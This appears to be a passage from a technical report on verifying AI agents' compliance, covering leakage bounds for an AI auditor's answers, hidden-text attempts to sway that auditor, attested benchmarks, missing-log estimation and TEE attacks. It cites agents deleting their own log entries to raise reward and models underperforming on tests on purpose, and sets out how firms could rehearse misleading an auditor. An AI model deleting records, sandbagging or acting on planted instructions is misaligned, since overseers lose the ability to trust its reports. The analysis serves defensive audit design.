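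### How much 40 answers can reveal

Each answer is one of four words, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. With K questions and a set A of permitted answers,

leakage ≤ K × log₂|A| = 40 × 2 = 80 bits

A session can produce 4⁴⁰, or 2⁸⁰, possible sequences of answers, so the regulator can learn at most 80 bits of information from the words. Rowstron concludes that nobody could reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights from one session.

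An honest regulator would get closer to 40 bits, because most answers are true or false. A dishonest one could try to use all four words, for example by asking the AI auditor to say "true" if an order was below $12,500, "false" if it was between $12,500 and $25,000, and so on. The AI auditor might refuse, but if it answered, the filter would let the answer through.

| Secret | Possible values | Four-way answers needed |
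|---|---|---|
| Whether a client is about to sell a company | 2 | 1 |
| An order in whole dollars, up to $50,000 | 50,000 | 8 |
| A US Social Security number | 1 billion | 15 |
| A 256-bit key | 2²⁵⁶ | 128 |

One session could therefore reveal the exact amounts of five orders, or two clients' Social Security numbers. The bound works well for long secrets, but many of the brokerage clients' secrets are short. A single answer about a planned sale could be worth more to a trader than the rest of the record.

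Outsiders can also learn more by repeating sessions. Four sessions would be enough to extract the 256-bit key, and one a week would allow 4,160 bits a year. Two outsiders could also divide the questions between them and pool the answers. The brokerage should therefore set a total limit for each part of the record, across all sessions and all outsiders, instead of resetting the limit to 40 each time. Rowstron also suggests letting the company approve each question in advance, which would stop the trick with the four price bands, but if it had something to hide, it could use the same power to reject awkward questions.

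The formula covers only the words in each answer, so it misses anything the regulator learns from how long an answer takes. If the regulator could reliably tell eight different response times apart, each answer could reveal up to 3 more bits, and the total could rise from 80 to 200 bits. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but didn't build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

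Duddu and He have their main model produce a fixed number of tokens every time and discard the padding. Their system may still leak information through the timing of its second stage, because an answer that needed rewriting took about 40 seconds and one that didn't took about 11.

### How reliable the answers are

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers with public code, treating the code as private. The questioning agent had the paper, and the AI auditor had access to the code. There were five questions for each paper and its code. The two main questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The other three covered completeness and testing, overall quality, and whether the cryptography was correct.

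An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 small questions, so a strict limit of 40 would have cut a third of the audits short. The longest needed 54, which raises the bound to 108 bits.

On the two main questions, 37 of the 42 answers were a plain yes. Rowstron checked the other five and judged them correct. One codebase, for instance, lacked the changes to Linux that its paper described. In another case, the AI auditor found no experiment scripts for a system called Sarathi-Serve, but the paper says they are in a different branch of the code, which the AI auditor apparently didn't have. Its answers cover only the files it is given, so a brokerage that supplied the wrong folder could fail an audit in the same way.

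As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase. The system answered no to both main questions all 21 times. This shows that the system doesn't approve everything, but the test is easy because a random paper usually describes a different program. A regulator is more likely to face a subtle flaw, such as a cap check that works except for orders in foreign currencies. The system did catch one subtler mismatch when Rowstron audited a draft of his own paper. It detected that the code lacked the limits on questions that the draft described.

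The code hadn't changed in the control, so the answers to the other three questions should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. (Rowstron gives a figure below 20%, which is right only if the total includes the two main questions.) He calls these questions more subjective, which is fair for "good prototype quality", but whether the cryptography is correct has a right answer. Eight of the 21 answers to that question changed, five of them between yes and no. A regulator shouldn't fine a brokerage based on one such answer. It could ask the question several times and have a person review any case where the answers differ, though repeated questions would leak more information.

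Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, a coding assistant with full access to the code, review the verdicts. It agreed with every answer to the two main questions and disputed 11 of the others, at least in part. In one case it didn't find the insecure, home-made cryptography that the verdict had criticised. The review wasn't independent, because Gemini CLI was given the verdicts and came from the same family of models as the AI auditor.

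### Who else sees the data

The experiments didn't test the design's privacy protections. The processor in Rowstron's test machine lacked the necessary security features, so he emulated the TEE and its attestation. The AI auditor also sent material to a remote commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for analysis.

For the brokerage, that would mean passing client messages to the model's provider in order to check that no client data had left the firm. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and lets the audited company use its own account with a provider, so any existing confidentiality agreement still applies. The regulator would also need separate evidence of which model replied.

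The alternative is to run a smaller open model inside the TEE. Duddu and He show that this is practical on current hardware, with attestation adding less than 0.2% to the running time. But Rowstron's results don't show how well a model of that size would judge the brokerage's messages.

Encryption can keep an outside auditor from seeing the data at all, though it permits only simple calculations. *Homomorphic encryption* lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The toy RSA key from the first section allows this for multiplication. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 3 as 27. Multiplying 8 by 27 and taking the remainder after division by 33 gives 18, which is the encryption of 6.

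*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more capable scheme to check an agent's tool calls before they run. Software on the user's side turns each call and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. An outside service calculates how closely the list resembles known unsafe examples and returns the encrypted scores. The user's software decrypts them and blocks the call if the highest score is above a threshold.

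Each calculation took 0.176 seconds in a typical set-up. On 1,252 tool calls, the system's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.84. The system would suit a brokerage that wants expert help without sharing client data, but not a sceptical regulator, because the brokerage's own software prepares the input and reads the result.

### When the audited material tries to sway the auditor

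A brokerage could hide text in its files telling the AI auditor to ignore violations. Rowstron doesn't try to keep such text out, because the AI auditor has to read the files, but his design makes the brokerage leave signed proof of the attempt. The brokerage must insert the text before it signs the file hashes, and when the AI auditor reads the text, it becomes part of a transcript that the brokerage also signs. This proof lasts even if the brokerage gets a clean certificate.

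That would deter a firm that expects someone to look. But after a clean audit the regulator has no particular reason to look, and the brokerage holds the readable copy of the transcript. Rowstron suggests that the regulator could ask whether the files contain any attempt to influence the AI auditor. But the model that answers has read the same files, and they may already have influenced it.

The evidence can also be ambiguous. Text can sway a model without looking like a command. A note saying "compliance reviewed these messages and found no client data" might be enough, and the brokerage could insist that the note was sincere. An agent's record also contains emails and web pages written by strangers, who could have planted instructions in them. The brokerage's signature would show that the text was in its files, but it wouldn't show that the brokerage put it there.

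A firm can also practise swaying the AI auditor. The auditor's code is public and it keeps no memory between sessions, so the brokerage could audit itself privately until it found wording that worked. Shumailov and colleagues raise a similar concern about open models, which attackers can use to develop misleading inputs on their own machines. None of Rowstron's experiments tried to sway the AI auditor, so they don't show how often this would succeed.

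Signed evidence is therefore enough only if somebody regularly checks it. The regulator could demand the full transcripts of a few randomly chosen audits, including ones the brokerage passed, and treat a missing transcript as a failure. It could also run a second model from a different developer over the same files, since wording that works on one model may not work on another. Even then, the regulator may discover a problem too late to help a client whose data has already reached a newspaper.

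### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

Before relying on an AI auditor, a regulator should test how often it misses violations, including when the files contain text meant to mislead it. The test material has to stay secret, or firms could study it and developers could train their models on it. The developer may also want to keep the model secret.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for this problem. They had ordinary safety benchmarks in mind, but it could equally be used to test an AI auditor:

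1. A TEE starts from a public program, creates a pair of keys and attests to them.
2. The developer encrypts its model for the TEE, and the tester does the same with its questions and scoring program.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sealed-off area and produces one overall score.
4. The TEE signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a transparency log.
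5. When the model later goes into service, another TEE checks that its hash matches the tested one. It attests to each reply along with the model's hash and score.

A user can therefore confirm that a reply came from the model that earned the published score, without seeing the model or the test. The developer and the tester learn little about each other's secrets from the score itself, because a percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values and so carries at most about 10 bits of information.

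The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it in limited memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| | CPU with TEE | CPU without TEE | GPU without TEE, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
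| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. The work costs 2.2 times as much in the TEE as on an unprotected CPU, and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the unprotected CPU with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and confidential GPUs showed a slowdown of only 4 to 8% in the tests described earlier. A new version that runs on them should therefore be far cheaper.

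Compression can also change the model's score. The developer can have a TEE attest that the small model came from the large one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the small model's result as an approximation of the large one's. But the two scores differed by 7.5 points on general knowledge, so a regulator should insist on testing the version that will do the audits.

A model may also deliberately do worse in a test than in use, and a TEE would still attest to the misleading score. A developer who can submit many versions of a model and see each score can keep whichever changes raise the score, even if they don't make the model a better auditor. To prevent this, the tester would have to limit attempts or keep replacing the questions.

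## How an auditor can tell that nothing was left out

Hash chains, attestations and proofs check only what exists, so they still hold if the brokerage's agent sends an order that is never recorded. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also unprompted when doing so raised their reward. Ordinary logging software also loses entries by accident.

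Proving that something doesn't exist is harder than proving that it does. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses this problem for states that want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Inspectors usually start with the other side's declarations and look for independent evidence that contradicts them. They can also count a resource that exists in a fixed quantity, such as chips. The more of it the declared activities use, the less remains for undeclared ones.

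### Closing every other route

If an agent sends client data through a service that issues no receipts, a system such as Sello has no record of it, and the owner's collection of receipts still looks complete. The best remedy is to make the recorded channel the only one that works. The Proof Gateway already refuses any order without a valid proof. If the exchange also rejected any order without the gateway's signature, the agent could not place an unrecorded order. Zhao similarly recommends that the mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers any email.

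The brokerage would have to run the agent on a machine whose only network connection leads to the gateway. Blocking email alone wouldn't be enough, because a web request can carry client data in its URL.

The gateway also has to record each action separately. Theodoro gave an agent a batch tool that runs a script of many operations in one call. The agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions, and the logs held one entry per script instead of one per operation.

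The regulator can test whether the gateway saw everything by comparing the agent's log with the exchange's list of orders. Zhao wants auditors to check in both directions. An order that appears only on the exchange's list is missing from the log, while one that appears only in the log may have been blocked by the cap check or invented. The exchange's list has to cover every account the firm can trade from, or the agent could use an account that the list leaves out.

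Receipts can also go missing after a service has issued them. Figuera warns that when an owner requests all the receipts filed under a token, a transparency log can leave some out, and those it returns will still verify. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log and searching it, or services can submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding a receipt requires all the logs to collude.

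### Estimating how many entries are missing

If every available record has gaps, an auditor can use the overlap between the records to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals.

Suppose the agent's log lists 80 actions. A second record, made from lasting effects such as changed files and delivered messages, lists 50, and 40 actions appear in both. The log contains 40 of the 50 actions in the second record, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the agent's actions, there were 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two records together list 90, so about 10 actions are in neither.

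Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying agents' sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forward log entries. The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. If the 23 excluded runs are counted as failures, the result is 269 of 300, just under the study's 90% target. About 40% of the actions left nothing in the record of lasting effects, but without that record, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

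Capture-recapture assumes that the logs don't lose some kinds of action more often than others. In one simulation, the logs lost 20% more of the operations that left no lasting effect. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning that it was wrong. A firm that deletes selected orders would violate the assumption in much the same way, so the method is poor at catching deliberate concealment, though it measures accidental loss well.

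Numbering every action is simpler and gives a more precise answer, provided they all pass through one gateway. When 5% of the actions in Theodoro's simulation bypassed the gateway, the estimate based on its numbers was almost always wrong.

### A second machine that nobody declared

An attestation covers only one virtual machine. The same computer could start a second one with a different model or no monitoring, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. The isolation that protects each virtual machine also keeps it from detecting the other. The regulator could receive a valid attestation from the compliant agent while a second agent traded on the same processor without the cap check.

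The brokerage can deal with this by keeping the key that signs its orders inside the approved TEE. A second agent could still run, but the exchange would reject its orders. This works less well for client data, because the brokerage already holds that data in readable form and can give it to any machine.

This approach doesn't work at all if the rule forbids a computation, such as training a model above a certain size. The second machine can run the computation without anyone's permission, so an inspector has to account for the computing power.

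### One per cent of a data centre

Gloria Z estimates what an operator could do with a small undeclared share of a data centre. Suppose it has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator secretly uses 1% of them:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

She rounds this to about 100 days. MIRI's proposed treaty sets 10²⁴ operations as its "strict threshold". Training rarely keeps chips at full speed, and at 40% of full speed the secret run would take about 290 days, but a treaty has to last for years. To stop a full-speed run from reaching the threshold within one year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the computing power, or 32 GPUs. Breakdowns and idle time could easily take up more computing power than that.

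Gloria Z lists proving that nothing was left out among the problems that have no settled design. The most detailed proposal is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. It assumes that the operator and the inspectors belong to rival states and that neither trusts the other's chips.

A network tap copies the traffic on the cables between a group of servers and the outside world. It sends the inspectors only hashes, and the operator keeps the data. A glass splitter gives the operator the same stream of hashes, so the operator can check that the tap sends nothing else. Stock exchanges already use taps, but without the hashing. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp traffic on its network.

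The operator can't later deny traffic that the tap has hashed. But the tap misses any computation whose results stay inside, and any data that leaves by another route, such as radio signals or the power line. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. At that speed, smuggling out a 100-gigabyte model would take 25 years, but a list of 10,000 clients' names, at 20 characters each, would take only 27 minutes.

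To re-run samples, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching traffic. Three sets of computers then repeat the work in a sealed-off room at the data centre. The operator trusts one set, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree.

The results have to match exactly, or the operator could hide messages in what look like rounding errors. Cankaya argues that exact matches are possible without slowing down the original work. The operator would have to record details such as the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together.

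Re-running declared work can expose an operator that exaggerates it to make its chips look fully occupied. If the auditor finds no false records in a sample, that also limits the share of all records likely to be false, however large the data centre is. But re-running can't reveal work that was never recorded.

Harack and colleagues say this kind of verification isn't sufficient on its own for computations that use outside tools such as the internet. A re-run can give the model the share price the tap recorded, but it can't show what a website did with the data the agent sent it.

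In a memory challenge, inspectors fill a GPU's spare memory with random noise, which nobody can compress, and then demand randomly chosen pieces of the model and the noise within a very short time. If the GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and the declared model takes up 60, the noise fills the other 20. An operator that had overwritten the noise with a second model would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for local memory.

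The test limits what the chip can hold while the test is running, but not what the chip computes afterwards, and it can't detect undeclared chips. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Electricity data can help inspectors find an undeclared data centre. Harack and colleagues say that inside a declared one, inspectors can't yet reliably tell what the chips are doing, even from detailed power readings. Researchers are still working on this, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an NVIDIA H200. In Gloria Z's example, the 100 secret GPUs would draw about 1% of the power, so inspectors could detect them with a meter only if they could predict the declared load with an error smaller than that.

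Detailed power readings can also endanger privacy. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that measuring a GPU's power 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the chip is in confidential mode. Measuring only a whole facility's total power is much safer.

All these checks apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. A state could make chips in secret, though this would take money and skilled people away from its declared production.

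### How soon states could do this

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and a more robust system covering more computing power would take one to three years. Monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take only months, while new mechanisms inside the chips would take several years.

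These estimates depend on a neutral data centre where both sides can run sensitive checks, and according to the report, it isn't clear that anyone can build one. Cankaya would put the sealed-off room in the operator's own facility instead. His design requirements are that states can install the system within weeks or months, and that it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Some of the parts don't exist yet, including a sufficiently secure device for removing hidden signals from network traffic.

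The draft also says little about how to add up the evidence across all the computing power, so one to three years seems optimistic for a system that must account for 99.7% of it.

### What the brokerage's regulator needs

Placing an order takes almost no computing power, so an inspection that accounted for 99.7% of a data centre's computing could still miss every forbidden order the brokerage placed. The brokerage's regulator therefore needs different checks from those used to verify a treaty.

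| Check | Brokerage's regulator | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|
| A single route to the exchange | Essential | Little use, because secret training needs no exchange |
| Comparison with outside records | Essential | Useful, with intelligence and electricity data as the outside records |
| Network taps | Useful around the agent's machines | Central |
| Re-running samples | Useful for disputed decisions | Central |
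| Memory challenges and power readings | Unnecessary | Useful as extra evidence |

A network tap on the agent's machines would be most useful for checking the rule against sending out client data, since no exchange keeps a list of the agent's messages. The regulator could check whether each outgoing message matched an entry in the agent's log. The brokerage would have to keep the keys to its encrypted traffic, or nobody could read the messages later.

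A national regulator could also build a neutral facility and let industry and privacy groups inspect it, as Harack and colleagues suggest. The regulator could then show that its checks can't expose personal data or business secrets.

None of this would catch an employee who copies the client list onto a personal laptop and runs an agent there. According to Zhao's analysis, an action could still have bypassed every recorded path even if the log matches an independent record. The regulator might learn of such a leak only when a client discovers that a stranger has their details.

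## Where trust in the hardware and the cryptography can fail

Copying client data onto a laptop bypasses the audit system, but someone who can forge an attestation or a signature can pass every check while still using the system. Before relying on attestations and signatures, the regulator needs to know who could forge them, what resources forgery would take, and whether old evidence stays reliable as attacks improve.

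### What the user of a TEE has to trust

Even after someone has reviewed the agent's code, the regulator still relies on the chip that runs it. Modern processors take many shortcuts to save time, and some of these have leaked protected data. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, two well-known attacks that exploit such shortcuts, and notes that giving up some of the shortcuts would slow chips down. The chip also runs firmware, software from the manufacturer that sets up the protection and helps produce the attestation. Outsiders can rarely inspect the chip's design or the factory. An auditor might get permission, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

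The regulator also depends on timely updates. Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, reports from chips with the old firmware are no longer reliable, so the regulator needs a current list of acceptable versions. This complicates audits of past activity. If a flaw becomes public in November, the regulator can't tell whether someone at the brokerage already knew about it in April, when the firm produced an attestation that looked sound.

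The audit also depends on the manufacturer keeping its root key secret. The regulator checks a report with the chip's public key, and it accepts that key because the manufacturer's root key signed the chip's certificate. Anyone else with the root key could create a key pair on a laptop and certify it as belonging to a chip. They could then sign a report containing the measurement of the approved cap check and the regulator's fresh nonce. The report would pass all the regulator's checks, even though the cap check never ran and the chip doesn't exist.

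The manufacturer could do this, and so could a thief, a dishonest employee or a government that forced the manufacturer to cooperate. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

The key from a single chip is less powerful. Its holder can sign false reports as that chip from any machine, but can't make up identities for new chips.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server. At least five more followed in 2026, all of them software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP.

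| Attack | Hardware | What it defeats | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older memory (DDR4) | Secrecy and integrity, and Intel's attestation | Limited physical access and under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with older memory | Secrecy and attestation | Physical access and about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current memory (DDR5) | Secrecy and attestation | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 |
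| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity of the protected virtual machine | Control of the host's software |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Control of the host's software |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on third-generation EPYC chips | Attestation | Software alone |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy | Control of the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines |
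| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware |

A loss of secrecy would expose the data of the brokerage's clients, but broken attestation matters more to the regulator because the firm could then produce a valid report for software it never ran.

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that the attack leaves no trace and is hard to fix because the weakness is in the hardware. It mentions data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap's researchers also considered blockchain networks that rely on SGX, such as Phala Network and Secret Network, where an attacker could expose confidential transactions or collect rewards dishonestly. The owner of a machine in these networks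 may have a motive to cheat, as may the owner of a machine used in an audit.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the physical attacks because it works on recent servers. According to The Hacker News, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any TEE, so an attestation report for a confidential GPU could also be false. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes once an attacker has access to the machine and controls its operating system.

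The attacks of 2026 show that keeping people away from the server isn't enough. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, succeeded every time and let a malicious host read and change supposedly protected memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how BadFuse extracts the secret from which an AMD chip derives its signing keys. As the title suggests, an attacker can then forge a report that the chip is fully updated, so requiring recent firmware wouldn't protect the regulator. Refusing attestations from that generation of chips would be safer.

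### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD treat software attacks as flaws to fix. AMD gave StackWarp a low severity rating and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025, six months before the attack became public. CISPA, the German research centre that discovered StackWarp, lists processors from five generations of AMD's Zen design as vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) mentions AMD updates for Mior and Skyfall dated August, three months before publication. An operator that installed them promptly was protected when the details came out.

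Intel (2025) said that the physical attacks WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it wouldn't list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that an optional integrity setting on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for the newer servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls TEE.fail out of scope and says AMD plans no fix.

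The manufacturers have a reasonable case, because they built these products mainly for companies that rent computers in the cloud, where the threat is an intruder or a dishonest administrator working through software. Guards, cameras and locked cages deal with most of the remaining risk. Intel says that anyone relying on a platform should understand how good its physical security is.

### When the audited firm owns the machine

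In an audit, unlike in the usual arrangement, the party being checked may control the hardware. If the brokerage runs its agent on a server in its own office, it controls the building, the operating system and the start-up firmware, and it can open the server unobserved. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, which is 2% of one order at the $50,000 cap.

An attestation from such a server can still show that a hacker on the network didn't replace the agent, or that a careless employee didn't deploy the wrong version. It is much weaker evidence if the brokerage itself has decided to deceive its regulator.

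Most firms probably wouldn't attempt this attack. The brokerage would need a skilled person to carry it out and keep quiet about it, and could lose its licence if the attack were discovered. It also has easier ways to cheat, such as entering a false amount in its own database or sending an order through an undeclared account. The regulator should prevent those first, since secure hardware won't help while they remain possible.

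A state that wants to train a forbidden model has far more to gain and far more to spend. Gloria Z points out that it may have large intelligence services, influence over manufacturers, and access to the machines before inspectors arrive. It could copy a chip's key before installing the server, or compel a manufacturer on its territory to sign false certificates. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so another country would have good reason to doubt their attestations about American data centres. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't depend only on manufacturers from one country.

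### Remedies for the hardware

*Hosting by a third party.* The brokerage could rent a protected virtual machine from a cloud company. The brokerage's staff would then have no physical access to the server and no control over its hypervisor, so they could not carry out most of the attacks in the table without help from someone at the cloud company. Renting a whole server would be less safe, because the brokerage might then control the hypervisor.

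The regulator must also check that the report came from one of the cloud company's chips. Otherwise the brokerage could buy a second-hand server, extract the server's key and use it to sign reports from its own office. Intel suggests that machine owners identify the certificates of the platforms they control, so the cloud company could give the regulator a list of its platforms' certificates.

This is the best immediate remedy for a national regulator, which gets better evidence of the brokerage's conduct. However, clients have to trust one more company, because the cloud company's staff now have the physical access that the brokerage's staff have lost and could use it to read client data.

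*Attestations from several manufacturers.* The brokerage could run the cap check on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the exchange could require both signatures. If a dishonest firm had a 5% chance of forging each one, and the two chances were independent, it would succeed with both only 0.25% of the time:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Chips from two manufacturers don't fail independently in practice, because the TEE.fail attack works on both companies' chips with similar equipment. Adding a second manufacturer therefore protects better against a stolen or misused root key than against an attack on the server. Under a treaty, each side could require a chip from a manufacturer it trusts, if both manufacturers make suitable chips.

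OpenTitan and Caliptra are public designs for a *root of trust*, the small part of a chip that checks its start-up software and guards its keys. Researchers can look for mistakes and back doors in these designs. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But researchers can't tell from a published design whether the factory followed it, and a secure root of trust doesn't stop someone from attacking the main memory, as happened in 2025 when researchers did so.

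An open design also doesn't determine who creates and certifies the keys. A *physically unclonable function* can help by deriving a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so nobody has to generate the key and put it on the chip. Somebody still has to record which public keys belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest record keeper could add a false key.

A range proof doesn't rely on the hardware, so if an attacker defeats the brokerage's TEE, the proof still shows that the committed amount was within the cap. The regulator loses only the evidence of where the amount came from. If the exchange signs the commitment, the regulator doesn't need the TEE for this rule.

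The rule about client data is harder to verify. A proof of inference could show that the filter's model classified a given text as safe, but not that the agent sent that text or that the classification was correct.

### What the cryptography assumes

A proof without special hardware still depends on some mathematical problem, such as the *discrete logarithm*, being too hard to solve. In the toy Schnorr protocol, anyone could find the secret by trying powers of 2 until one left a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Real systems use far larger groups, and nobody has published a method that finds the secret fast enough on ordinary computers. Many signatures rely on a version of this problem based on elliptic curves. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, the key that WireTap extracts from Intel's chips is used for one such type of signature, ECDSA.

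Pedersen commitments depend on the same assumption. The brokerage must not know how to write H as a multiple of G. Suppose it discovers that H = 4G, and it has committed to an order for 73 (in thousands of dollars) with the random number 10:

73G + 10H = 113G

37G + 19H = 113G

It can now open the same commitment as 37, using the random number 19. It could also create a valid range proof for an order that broke the cap.

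The amount would stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible amount matches the commitment with some random number. Bulletproofs preserve this property, so someone who learned to compute discrete logarithms in ten years' time could forge new proofs but couldn't use the old ones to find out what clients had traded.

If someone finds a way to break a public-key encryption method, they can read messages encrypted with it years earlier, provided they kept copies. Hash chains and Merkle trees depend only on the security of the hash function, as do some zero-knowledge proofs, including a family called STARKs. These proofs usually take up much more space than Bulletproofs.

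| Part of the audit | Typical assumption | If it fails: secrecy | If it fails: credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle root | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Not directly affected | The firm might replace old entries |
| Attestation or receipt | Nobody can forge the signature | Not directly affected | Attackers can forge and backdate evidence |
| Pedersen commitment with a Bulletproof | Discrete logarithms are hard | Amounts stay hidden | The firm can prove false amounts |
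| Record under public-key encryption | Factoring or discrete logarithms are hard | Old copies become readable | Not directly affected |

### The statement of 5 December 2026

These assumptions became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods intended to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

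Three US government agencies had already given a similar assessment in a statement published by the NSA on 2 December. They said the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but don't present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic reported. It wants organisations to adopt those standards faster, starting with critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

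Nobody outside the group that knows the details can tell whether the weaknesses affect a particular attestation, receipt or proof. The regulator therefore has no basis for rejecting evidence that uses today's signatures or for assuming that it will still be convincing in ten years. The companies also say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A software update can replace a vulnerable method for future signatures, but it can't repair the ones the brokerage collected last year.

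The post-quantum methods may have weaknesses too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production systems were at risk. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says the NSA's call for a rapid switch surprised him because the new algorithms are all relatively young. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is more optimistic. He thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is still choosing replacements.

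### Records that have to last for years

The brokerage needs to treat secrecy and credibility separately, because it can renew old evidence but can't take back an encrypted file that someone has copied. Encrypting the file again with a better method protects only the new copy. The NSA warns, in the announcement that Schneier quotes, that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later.

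Putting encrypted client data in a public log, as Sello does with its receipts, is risky because anyone can download the receipts now and decrypt them later if the encryption is broken. A decrypted receipt reveals only a hash of the order, but that may be enough to guess the order. It would be safer to publish a commitment and keep the encrypted receipt where only the owner and a few named parties can fetch it.

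Suppose the exchange signs a receipt in 2026 and someone learns to forge that kind of signature in 2030. The regulator can still rely on the receipt if an outside witness recorded its hash in 2026, before anyone could forge the signature, and the hash function remains secure. Without that record, the regulator can't distinguish the real receipt from one forged in 2030 and backdated.

The brokerage can extend this protection by periodically hashing its old records, with their signatures and certificates, and having a witness sign the hash with a newer method before the old method fails. It could also require two signatures on each new receipt, one conventional and one post-quantum, so that a forger would have to break both.

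Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to replace algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them. The brokerage can replace the algorithms in its log fairly easily, but its chips are harder to change because their attestation keys depend on secrets and circuits fixed at the factory. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure. Before buying servers for a long-lived audit system, the brokerage should ask whether the manufacturer can change the attestation signature, and whether an update can do it securely.

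### A correct proof and a faulty program

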